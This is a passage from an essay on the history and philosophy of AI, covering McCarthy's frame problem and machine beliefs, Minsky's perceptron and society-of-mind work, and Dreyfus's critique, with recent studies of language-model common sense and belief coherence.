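Jerry Fodor took this point furthest. He argued that when people decide what to believe, anything they know could turn out to matter, so a fact about plants might bear on a question about stars. No filing system could then mark the relevant facts in advance. He also argued that whether the rule "most things stay the same" holds depends on which properties one counts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then turns every particle in the universe into a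 fridgeon.

Fodor's argument shows that no method can guarantee finding every relevant fact with little computation. People have no such method either, and they sometimes forget their passports or buy sofas that won't fit through the door. To match human common sense, a machine only needs to guess quickly and well which facts matter, and whether it can do so is a question for experiment.

### The walk to the car wash

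A question that spread online in February 2026 tests such guesses. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Some people discussing the answers online connected the mistake with the frame problem.

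The advice taker could have got this right if somebody had given it the goal "the car is clean" and a rule that a car wash cleans only cars that are there. Language models don't need anyone to write that rule, because their training data includes many texts about car washes, but they may not use that information.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking should fade as the distance grows. For the car wash, distance should make no difference. In all seven models the two curves had nearly the same shape, and the need for the car only shifted the car-wash curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and changed to driving only between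 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In McCarthy's logic a condition on an action either holds or does not, but in these models the need for the car was one influence among several, and a short distance could outweigh it.

A correct answer can also mislead, since a model that always recommends the more cautious option will get the car wash question right. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the right answer. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the cautious option.

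| | When it was needed | When it was not | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models Li and colleagues tested did worse than the raters. The human figure is a little high, because the study included only pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

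Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, together with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. This result is a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a model fail, and stronger models have since appeared. Their follow-up is more informative, because when they asked models about the same facts without the distracting task, the models showed most of the knowledge they had seemed to lack.

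*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from varying the instructions around the car wash question. With a short prompt that laid out a way to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the same prompt inside two longer sets of instructions, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials for one set and 6 of 20 for the other. Adding irrelevant sentences to an advice taker might slow it down, but could not remove a conclusion it had already reached.

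These findings count against applying McCarthy's commitment to language models. What a model appears to know depends partly on the task, so its knowledge is not separate from how it uses that knowledge. Yet these models fulfil his main hope for the advice taker, because anyone can change what they do by typing a plain sentence, without knowing anything about how they work.

Leading models look better on older tests of common sense. *BrainBench* (2026) notes that they now come close to human performance on most of these tests, and gives this as a reason new ones are necessary. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 openly available models four widely used tests and eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge, to see whether the test scores predicted performance on the tasks. The scores did so consistently for only a few tasks, such as following what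 a character falsely believes. The models were fairly old, but the result suggests that common sense is not one ability that a single score can measure.

### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy (1979) also asked, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, when it makes sense to say that a machine believes something. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

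McCarthy's simplest case was the thermostat. It can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on, and it need not understand the concept of cold. A thermostat already had a purpose by the 1943 definition, because negative feedback controls it, and McCarthy now gave it beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. Searle, who invented the Chinese room, cited the example as a sign of how badly AI had gone wrong.

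Ascribing beliefs becomes useful with more complicated machines. When a computer shared by many users won't run somebody's program, an engineer may ask whether the system believes that the user's quota is exhausted, or that the user has just had a turn. The engineer can often test these guesses without knowing much about the code. McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs is useful even to someone who has the complete program, because its present state may be hard to observe and simulating it may take too long.

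He did not think that one could define a single belief in isolation. A proposed set of beliefs has to be good as a whole, and he listed what makes it good:

- It contains the obvious consequences of its members and is as consistent as possible.
- It changes in reasonable ways, through observation, communication or inference, and not too quickly.
- It explains the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals.
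- It fits what the machine says, unless the machine has a reason to lie.
- It contains no more beliefs than the explanation needs.

The last condition rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. McCarthy compared the method to breaking a code. Nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different sensible readings of a long message.

Dennett had published a similar view in 1971. He argued that one can predict a chess program's moves from its physics or its design, but that it is often easier to assume the program wants to win and will choose the moves it believes will help. He called this the intentional stance, and held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways the stance reliably predicts. McCarthy agreed with much of this, but wanted criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines. He thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much,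 since they had beliefs about positions but almost none about chess in general.

McCarthy and Dennett also disagreed about whether a machine's internal states matter when attributing beliefs to it. McCarthy assigned beliefs to those states. He thought behavioural definitions of mental states were too weak, because one mental state can keep another from showing in behaviour. For example, a polite person may think someone is thick-headed and never say so. McCarthy's approach therefore gives researchers a reason to look inside a machine, whereas on Dennett's view successfully predicting its behaviour is enough.

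### Whether language models have beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for belief in language models by trying to predict their answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden villain in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked sixteen questions about each case, some about how probable something was and others asking for a decision that depended on it. They then used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest.

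This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often changed their decisions when the same choice was worded differently. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third, because at one third the expected gain equals the expected loss (2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3). Weaker models often required a higher chance of winning when the choice was presented as a bet than when the instruction simply stated the threshold. The strongest model was nearly consistent.

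This is what McCarthy asked for when he said that beliefs should explain behaviour, and it is good evidence that belief is a useful way to describe the best models in decisions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that nothing happens inside a language model except digital electronics, and that the intentional stance misleads its users. The first claim would count equally against beliefs in people, because someone could say that nothing happens inside a brain except chemistry. McCarthy's engineer can know that a computer is only electronics and still need to ask what it believes about a user's quota. The warning about users is more reasonable, since people who hear "it believes" may assume it has feelings and loyalties too.

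*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a subtler objection. A model's words may refer to things in the world, as some philosophers argue, without the model meaning anything by them. On that view, a true sentence from a model is evidence about its words, not its mind.

Other critics accept the idea of belief but find that models do badly by its standards. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that an internal state counts as a belief only if it meets conditions close to McCarthy's. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarizes them, the state must stay consistent when the wording changes, the same method must detect it across different subjects, and altering it must change what the model does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) includes accuracy among the conditions, and cites evidence that the probabilities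 models report break basic rules, such as that the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence, and treats coherence as a matter of degree. McCarthy allowed for this in 1979, remarking that people would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as they already do to each other.

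McCarthy's condition that beliefs should not change too quickly is harder for language models to meet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that their beliefs shift easily with the context, and a model may take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the models wrote first, and the other half appeared even when the reasoning was the same. Such a belief belongs partly to the model and partly to a single conversation, so anyone who ascribes it has to say which they mean.

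## Minsky: models, perceptrons and a mind made of parts

McCarthy asked in 1979 when it is fair to say that a machine has beliefs. Marvin Minsky had already asked what an intelligent machine would believe about itself, and he expected it to think it had a mind as well as a body. Minsky came to this question from neural networks. In 1951, while he was a graduate student, he and Dean Edmonds built a machine with about forty artificial synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passed a signal on with a certain probability, and together the synapses simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. When the rat did well, an operator pressed a button, and the machine raised the probabilities of the synapses that had just passed signals.

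Minsky's doctoral thesis at Princeton, finished in 1954, was also about neural networks. Kitchen Closet's *The Man Who Buried His Teacher*, an essay critical of Minsky, recounts that Wiener and Shannon were among those who supported his fellowship at Harvard. Within a few years he had moved to programs that manipulate symbols. The maze machine already had the problem that he later criticized in neural networks, since its button rewarded every recent signal, including any that had sent the rat the wrong way.

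### Which decision deserves the credit

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky divided the problems of the new field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Pattern recognition, learning and planning all reduce the search, as Newell and Simon's heuristics do. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths. If the machine can first find four intermediate goals, it has five searches of four steps each, or 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 paths. Minsky concluded that almost any ability to plan is worth having, even if most plans fail.

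Hill-climbing is a simple way to learn, in which a machine changes a setting slightly and keeps the change if the result improves. Minsky thought this would fail on hard problems because of what he called the mesa phenomenon, where most small changes make no difference and a few make a huge one. The machine then wanders over a flat surface with no slope to follow.

Minsky used the term "credit-assignment problem" for the difficulty of dividing the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. Suppose a machine makes 40 choices in a game of draughts and then learns only whether it won, lost or drew. By Wiener's measure, a result with three equally likely values carries as much information as about 1.6 yes-or-no decisions, or 0.04 for each choice, so even a win may not show which choices helped. Giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions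 hardly depend on one another, and Minsky thought that machines limited to such cases could solve only weak problems.

Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It produced 64 instructions at random, ran them, and made each instruction more likely to appear again if the whole program worked. The tasks were tiny, such as computing "and" for two binary digits, yet the program took about 1,000 times longer to learn them than pure chance would have taken. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so rewarding them one at a time gave credit to the wrong things.

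Minsky saw two better approaches. Newell had proposed breaking a problem into goals, so that reaching each one counts as a success. Samuel's draughts program compared its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it got by looking several moves ahead, and treated the difference as an error, so it could learn at every move. Temporal-difference learning, now a standard method, works on the same principle.

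Minsky also sketched a machine that learns which events tend to come before a reward and then rewards itself when they occur. He warned that its values might drift. Developers of language models now do something similar when they train a second network to predict people's approval and use its scores to reward the language model.

Minsky expected little of neural networks that started with almost no structure, writing that they would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed systems in solving problems. He also doubted that intelligence was a single thing to look for inside a program. To him the word meant little more than the "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". Turing had made a similar remark in 1948.

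### What a machine would say about itself

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky defined a model by its use. One thing is a model of another only for a particular observer, and only as far as it helps that observer find out what they want to know about the other thing. A street map is a good model of a city for a taxi driver but a poor one for an engineer who needs to know how steep the hills are. Minsky argued that leaving out the observer leads to circular talk about a thing's "essential features".

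A woman who can say what would happen if she dropped a glass, without dropping it, must have something inside her that she can consult in place of the glass and the floor. Minsky called this her model of the world. Because her actions affect the world, it has to include a model of herself. She can use that model of herself to answer the question "How tall are you?" She can answer "What kind of thing are you?" only by describing her model of herself, and for that she needs a model of the model.

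According to Minsky, people's models of the world and of themselves have two loosely joined parts. One deals with physical things, such as weight and support, and the other with goals, meanings and social life. A person describing this self-model will naturally report having a body and a mind. When asked how the two are connected, the person gives confused answers because the boundary between the parts is confused. Minsky thought that even a complete scientific theory of the mind would not remove the division from everyday thought, just as chemistry has survived quantum theory because the basic ideas of physics are too remote to be useful for practical chemical problems.

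Minsky conjectured that the idea of free will comes from a defence against feeling controlled. People notice that rules explain some of their behaviour. Attributing the rest to chance would be just as humiliating as being controlled, so they add a third part, a will, to their model of themselves. They can say nothing definite about the will, because whenever they find a regularity in their behaviour, they move it to the part that follows rules.

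Minsky saw no paradox in a machine that contains a model of itself. The model can be simpler than the machine. A Turing machine can even print its own complete description and use it to work out what it would do in some situation. But it cannot follow each of its steps as it happens, because it would never get past the first one.

Minsky's account explains why people believe in a separate mind and free will. He gave no experimental evidence, but the explanation is plausible because both beliefs are theories that people hold about themselves. Pain is harder to explain this way. Minsky says that an infant is neither a dualist nor a monist because its self-model has too little structure. Yet an infant can presumably be in pain, so having a feeling does not seem to require a self-model detailed enough to produce talk about feelings.

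A beginner at the piano consults the rules of notation for every note, while an experienced player no longer does. Minsky suggested that people are more conscious when they work in the beginner's way, because they can examine the next step before taking it. This might explain which activities people can attend to and describe, but not why any of them feels like something.

A defender of Minsky could answer that nothing is left to explain. If a self-model would make a machine insist that it had feelings whether or not it had any, then people's insistence that they have feelings is poor evidence of anything beyond their own self-models. This argument works well against the claim that feelings are non-physical, which depends on how things seem to people when they think about themselves, but less well against the claim that a toothache hurts. In 2018 the philosopher David Chalmers named the task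 of explaining why people make such claims about their feelings the "meta-problem" of consciousness, but he does not think that solving it would show feelings to be an illusion.

Language models are a poor test of Minsky's prediction about machines. They learned to talk about minds from people who believed they had minds, and developers train them how to answer questions about themselves. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing a machine for consciousness by keeping it away from all human talk of consciousness and seeing whether it developed ideas about it on its own. On Minsky's account, passing the test would show only how the machine modelled itself.

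### The perceptron and exclusive-or

While Minsky was turning to symbols, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was building the best-known neural network of the period. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had 400 inputs in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 "association units" that each received signals from up to 40 inputs, and 8 output units. Training changed only the connections to the output units.

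An output unit works like a McCulloch-Pitts cell with adjustable connections. With two inputs, it adds *a* if the first is on and *b* if the second is on, and fires if the total reaches a threshold *t*. When it fires wrongly, the learning rule lowers the strength of each active connection by 1 and raises *t* by 1. When it wrongly stays silent, the rule does the opposite. If a unit learning "or" starts from *a* = *b* = 0 and *t* = 1 and is given the four cases in turn, repeatedly, four corrections bring it to *a* = *b* = *t* = 1, which is right in every case. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting gives the right answers, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

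For "exclusive-or", no such setting exists. The unit must fire if exactly one input is on, which gives four conditions.

| First input | Second input | Unit should | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stay silent | 0 < *t* |
| 1 | 0 | fire | *a* ≥ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | fire | *b* ≥ *t* |
| 1 | 1 | stay silent | *a* + *b* < *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is greater than *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition.

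One extra unit between the inputs and the output lets the network compute exclusive-or. The unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output's total. With *a* = *b* = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the total is 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. J. K. Hawkins explained in a 1961 review that exclusive-or needs an intermediate layer, so researchers knew this years before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

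The main results of *Perceptrons* concern larger tasks. Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had worked with the psychologist Jean Piaget, joined Minsky at MIT in 1963. They were interested in machines that combine many local observations, so they studied perceptrons whose association units are each connected to only part of the picture. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every input. Exclusive-or is the two-input case of this "parity" problem.

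They also proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its units takes input only from a small circle. One example is a figure made of three long parallel lines, with a short bar at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both bars go to the top line, the bottom line is separate. Moving either bar to the bottom line connects the figure, but moving both leaves the top line separate. No unit's circle reaches both ends, so moving both bars changes the perceptron's total by the sum of the changes from moving each one. If the first figure's total is *t* below the threshold and the two moves change it by *a* and *b*, the perceptron needs *a* ≥ *t* and *b* ≥ *t*, but also *a* + *b* < *t*. These conditions contradict each other, as they did for exclusive-or.

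An ordinary computer can solve both problems with a short program. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and that Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. This is a fair defense of the perceptron as a theory of the brain, but not as a general-purpose machine.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks that learn in several layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to such networks, but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

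### Did the book end the research?

Minsky claimed in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert told the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, with *Perceptrons* as their weapon. But Olazaran's interviews with the researchers showed that two of the three main American groups had stopped this line of research well before 1969.

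| Group | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bernard Widrow, Stanford University | Failed to find a general way to train several layers; by the mid-1960s had moved to antennas and filters, using the same learning rule |
| Charles Rosen, Stanford Research Institute | Ran short of money and ideas around 1965; hired one of Minsky's students and built the robot Shakey with symbolic methods |
| Frank Rosenblatt, Cornell University | Continued with little money until his death in 1971 |

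Widrow recalled that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers. Rosenblatt had listed his machine's weaknesses in 1962 and described recognising separate figures as one of the most baffling obstacles. Olazaran therefore calls *Perceptrons* the "last push" in a controversy that was already going against neural networks.

Despite these dates, Minsky may still be partly to blame. He had published some of the main criticisms in 1961 and argued about them with Rosenblatt before that, so they could have discouraged people long before the book appeared, as Olazaran thinks they did. The mathematician Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on networks, also complained of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility.

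Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) attributes the belief that neural networks had to be abandoned to the rise of symbolic AI, whose researchers needed to justify their place and funding. This explains well how a theorem about one layer came to be used against all networks, but it is less convincing about why people left the field, since Olazaran's own interviews show that a technical failure drove Widrow out. Cost may also have mattered. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that early computers saved expensive circuitry by reusing a small part of it, whereas special hardware for networks would have needed far more. None of this shows that the research would have flourished without *Perceptrons*.

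Backpropagation, the missing training method, became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. It solves the credit-assignment problem by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error. Suppose one connection multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3. An input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 5. A small change in the first number changes the output by three times as much, and a small change in the second changes it by twice as much. The procedure might therefore lower the first by 0.15 and the second by 0.10, which reduces the output to 1.85 × 2.9, or about 5.4.

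This does not work with Rosenblatt's all-or-none units, because a small change in a connection usually has no effect on the output, which is Minsky's mesa phenomenon. Researchers replaced the threshold with a smooth curve, so that small changes had small effects.

Minsky and Papert were wrong to judge the extension to many layers sterile, since today's language models are networks with many layers. They were closer to the truth in doubting that Rosenblatt's guarantee would carry over. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three threshold units is NP-complete, which means there is no known fast method that works in every case. Networks with many layers still learn well in practice without that guarantee.

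### Frames and learned models of the world

In the early 1970s, Minsky and Papert stated in their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* that thinking is based on "symbolic descriptions" and processes that work on them. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky proposed that these descriptions come in large chunks, which he called frames. A frame describes a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party, and has slots for the details. Most slots already contain a default value, assumed until something contradicts it.

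Minsky used a story about Jane, who is invited to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, but it makes no sound. A reader understands that Jane wants to buy the kite as a present and has no money, though the story states neither fact. The party frame has a slot for a present, and the reader's knowledge about presents includes the need to pay for one. If Jane finds a kite in the cupboard, the reader drops the assumption that she must buy it.

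The name is unrelated to McCarthy's frame problem, but defaults do answer his difficulty with conclusions that a reasoner may have to withdraw. Minsky's paper attacked logic for not allowing such withdrawals. Patrick Hayes replied that most of what frames do is ordinary logic in another notation, which is largely true, although defaults need something more. According to the encyclopedia article *Marvin Minsky*, the theory was in wide use by 1975. Its weakness was that people had to write the frames, and the program still had to find the right one. Minsky suggested that a frame that does not fit should point to a likely replacement.

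Networks now learn much of this knowledge from data, and researchers often call the result a world model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term informally for a compact representation that a system learns from what it senses, and treats it as a kind of memory. Minsky's definition instead requires that an observer can use the model to answer questions about experiments nobody has performed. A compact record of past weather maps could reproduce them all without showing how the weather would change if the sea were two degrees warmer.

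A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues comes closer to what Minsky meant. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second, much smaller network could then read the contents of each square from the first one's internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Reading the activity shows that the researchers can use it as a model of the board, and changing it shows that the network does too. However, Othello has only 64 squares, and Minsky's account of mind and free will depends on a model that includes its owner, which this one does not.

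### A society of simple parts

Minsky and Papert began developing the idea of a society of mind in the early 1970s, and Minsky published *The Society of Mind* in 1986. He argued that an explanation of intelligence has to end in parts that are not themselves intelligent, which he called agents. Each agent can do only simple things that require no mind. If the explanation ended instead in a small thinker inside the head, that thinker's intelligence would still need explaining.

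Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on Begin, which chooses a place, then Add, then End. Add in turn needs Find, Get and Put, and each of those needs simpler agents for seeing and moving. None of them knows what a tower is. Builder only switches other agents on and off, though from outside it seems to know how to build. Agents can also compete, as when the wish to build conflicts with hunger. Minsky proposed that a long conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens it against its rivals, so a child whose building is going badly is more likely to stop and eat.

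In Minsky's theory, memory works through K-lines. When someone solves a problem, a K-line forms that connects to the agents active at the time, and switching it on later returns those agents to a similar state. A K-line can also connect to agents that did nothing useful, much as the reward button on his 1951 machine could reinforce connections that had not helped.

This account has no place for a central self. Minsky (1984) had already criticised people who say they know what they want but cannot quite express it, because they assume that the mind contains a simple self with well-defined wishes. He later said, in a remark quoted in Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, that one event at a high level of the brain might combine 20 or 50 events at the level below, and that knowing everything about neurons would not explain the high level.

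*The Society of Mind* argues persuasively that simple parts could produce a mind, but it is much weaker as a theory of the human mind. Minsky gave few ways to check whether people have the many agents and mechanisms he named, and he never turned the whole account into a working program. Because he could add another agent to explain almost any behaviour, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

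The teams of AI agents that became common in 2025 and 2026 resemble Minsky's society in some ways. They split work into smaller jobs, and the team can finish something that no member did alone. In a typical team, one language model divides up a job, others write code or search for information, and another checks the results.

But each member of such a team is a complete language model that can converse, plan and write programs. If the team is intelligent, its members' own abilities explain much of that intelligence, and Minsky wanted to avoid that kind of explanation. The members also send each other sentences, which most of Minsky's agents could not understand, since they can only switch one another on or off.

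Minsky thought the power of intelligence came from "our vast diversity" rather than any single principle. Teams of AI agents are often copies of one model with different instructions. If three reviewers each independently miss a certain kind of error one time in five, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot could all miss it nearly one time in five.

A closer ancestor of these teams is Simon's work on organisations, which he and Newell brought into AI. Holme and Tsvetkova describe an early simulation by Kathleen Carley and colleagues in which several agents, each running Newell's Soar program, had to coordinate and communicate while finding goods in a warehouse to fill orders. Carley and Newell listed the abilities that a simulated member of an organisation needs, and said they had achieved all except the social ones, such as having a model of the other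 agents.

A single neural network is a better comparison for *The Society of Mind*. Its units only add up numbers and pass on a result, and none of them understands a sentence. Like Find and Get in Minsky's example, some attention heads in Llama3-70B do jobs that a person can name, such as treating words as variables. The likeness is incomplete, because researchers can so far name the jobs of only some parts of a large network. The jobs also emerged without anyone assigning them, as backpropagation adjusted the whole network at once. The network started with very little structure, which in 1961 Minsky had expected to be a hopeless way to begin.

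## Dreyfus and Weizenbaum on what the founders assumed

While Minsky and Papert were working out what perceptrons could not do, two of their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were examining the assumptions behind artificial intelligence as a whole. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers relied on undefended assumptions about the mind and the world, and that computers would fail wherever those assumptions were false. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought computers might become very intelligent, but argued that people should still keep some decisions for themselves.

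### A consultant at RAND

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's research, and he concluded that their programs could solve certain kinds of problems but gave no insight into intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the researchers to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and so spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

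He argued that digital programs leave out three things that people do when they think:

- Fringe consciousness is awareness of things one is not attending to. A chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded thinking aloud "zeroed in" on an undefended rook without reporting any search of the board.
- Essence/accident discrimination means telling what matters in a problem from what does not, as when someone sees that only the colours of the squares matter in the domino puzzle.
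- Ambiguity tolerance means understanding a remark without first removing every ambiguity. "Stay near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow astronaut on the moon.

Dreyfus also sorted intelligent activities into four kinds. Two of them, rote association (such as learning a maze by trial and error) and simple games (such as noughts and crosses), need none of these abilities, so a computer could handle them. The other two, complicated games like chess and activities without fixed rules like translation, do need them. Dreyfus thought significant progress on these would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

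### The four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that researchers stayed confident despite repeated disappointments with their programs because they treated four assumptions as axioms, although each was only a hypothesis.

| Assumption | What it claims | Closest founding text |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain, usually at the level of nerve cells, works by something like on/off switches | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 |
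| Psychological | The mind works on bits of information by following formal rules | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 |
| Epistemological | People can express everything they understand in logical relations | McCarthy, 1959 |
| Ontological | The world consists of facts that are logically independent of one another | Minsky's introduction to *Semantic Information Processing*, 1968 |

Dreyfus thought these ideas were so old that the builders of the digital computer saw no need to argue for them. Socrates had asked for a standard that would settle which actions are pious. Hobbes said that reason "is nothing but reckoning", and Leibniz hoped that people would one day end a dispute by saying "Let us calculate". On Dreyfus's account, the computer looked like the fulfilment of this tradition.

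The biological assumption rests on the fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not. Dreyfus replied that this does not make the brain digital. A nerve cell in the skin might fire 20 times a second under light pressure and 60 times under heavy pressure. If the rate carries the message, one extra pulse means very slightly more pressure, whereas changing one digit of a binary number can turn 6 (0110) into 14 (1110). Dreyfus cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had concluded that the nervous system was part digital and part analogue, but Dreyfus went beyond the evidence by suggesting that it was analogue throughout.

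Dreyfus was right about the pulses, but few founders of AI held the view he was attacking. McCulloch and Pitts came close to it, though they allowed for continuous changes in a cell's threshold. Turing denied in 1950 that the nervous system was a discrete-state machine. Newell and Simon said explicitly, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that they did not assume that brains and computers have similar hardware.

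The psychological assumption does fit Newell and Simon. They adopted it as a postulate, and four years after Dreyfus's book they stated it in a stronger form as the physical symbol system hypothesis. Dreyfus objected that a process can fit an equation without anything solving the equation. Planets stay in their orbits without solving differential equations. A chemical solution may reach equilibrium in moments, though a computer could need centuries to solve the corresponding equations. Similarly, a program might reproduce what people do even if people don't follow its rules. Turing had made a similar distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour, but he used it to defend thinking machines.

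Dreyfus also attacked the evidence. After some adjustment, Newell and Simon's program matched a record of one person solving a problem, with five exceptions, and they concluded that it gave a "general framework" for understanding such behaviour. Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That standard is too strict for psychology, where few theories predict one person's steps so closely, but a partial match with one person is still weak evidence for a general framework. Dreyfus was less fair when he extended the assumption to everyone in the field, since McCarthy and Hayes had admitted that people might only think they use facts.

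McCarthy came closest to making the epistemological assumption. In *Idle Worship*, a magazine review of Weizenbaum's book, Wood quotes McCarthy on formalising "every aspect of the real world". McCarthy's papers are more careful. He and Hayes did not think language could express everything people know, and they presented their approach as a bet rather than an axiom.

Dreyfus traced his objection to Aristotle, who remarked that no formula settles how far someone may go wrong before deserving blame. Somebody has to judge the case. If another rule tells the judge how to apply the formula, that rule needs applying too, and so on without end. A computer avoids this regress because its circuits carry out instructions without interpreting them, but only if its input describes the situation in the terms its instructions use. It can follow "Brake if the gap is under ten metres" once something has measured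 the gap, but "Drive considerately" still requires a judgement about what counts as considerate.

This led Dreyfus to the ontological assumption. Because a computer stores everything in bits, he reasoned, its programmers must believe that everything relevant about the world comes in "situation-free determinate elements". His criticism fits Minsky best. In 1968 Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, would be enough for a very great intelligence. Minsky's 1974 frames tied facts to familiar situations, which at least partly answered the criticism, but Dreyfus replied that a list of facts about a birthday party still leaves out most of what people understand by one.

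The weakest step in the book is the one from bits in the machine to separate facts in the world. A digital photograph consists of separate numbers, but no single number corresponds to a fact about the face in the picture. McCarthy and Hayes had also distinguished the form of the world from the form in which people can express their knowledge of it, so they could write sentences about a car and a desk without believing that reality was made of such sentences.

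### Skill, situation and the body

Dreyfus offered an alternative to these assumptions, an account of intelligence drawn from two phenomenologists, philosophers who start from careful description of experience. Martin Heidegger argued in 1927 that a carpenter who is hammering does not notice the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. The hammer makes sense as part of a job, along with the nails, the wood and the house, and the carpenter sees it as a separate thing mainly when it breaks. Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1945) described an organist who needs only about an hour's practice to play an unfamiliar instrument with more keyboards and differently placed stops. An hour is too short to memorise the position of each stop, and the organist instead gets used to the instrument much as a driver gets used to a new car.

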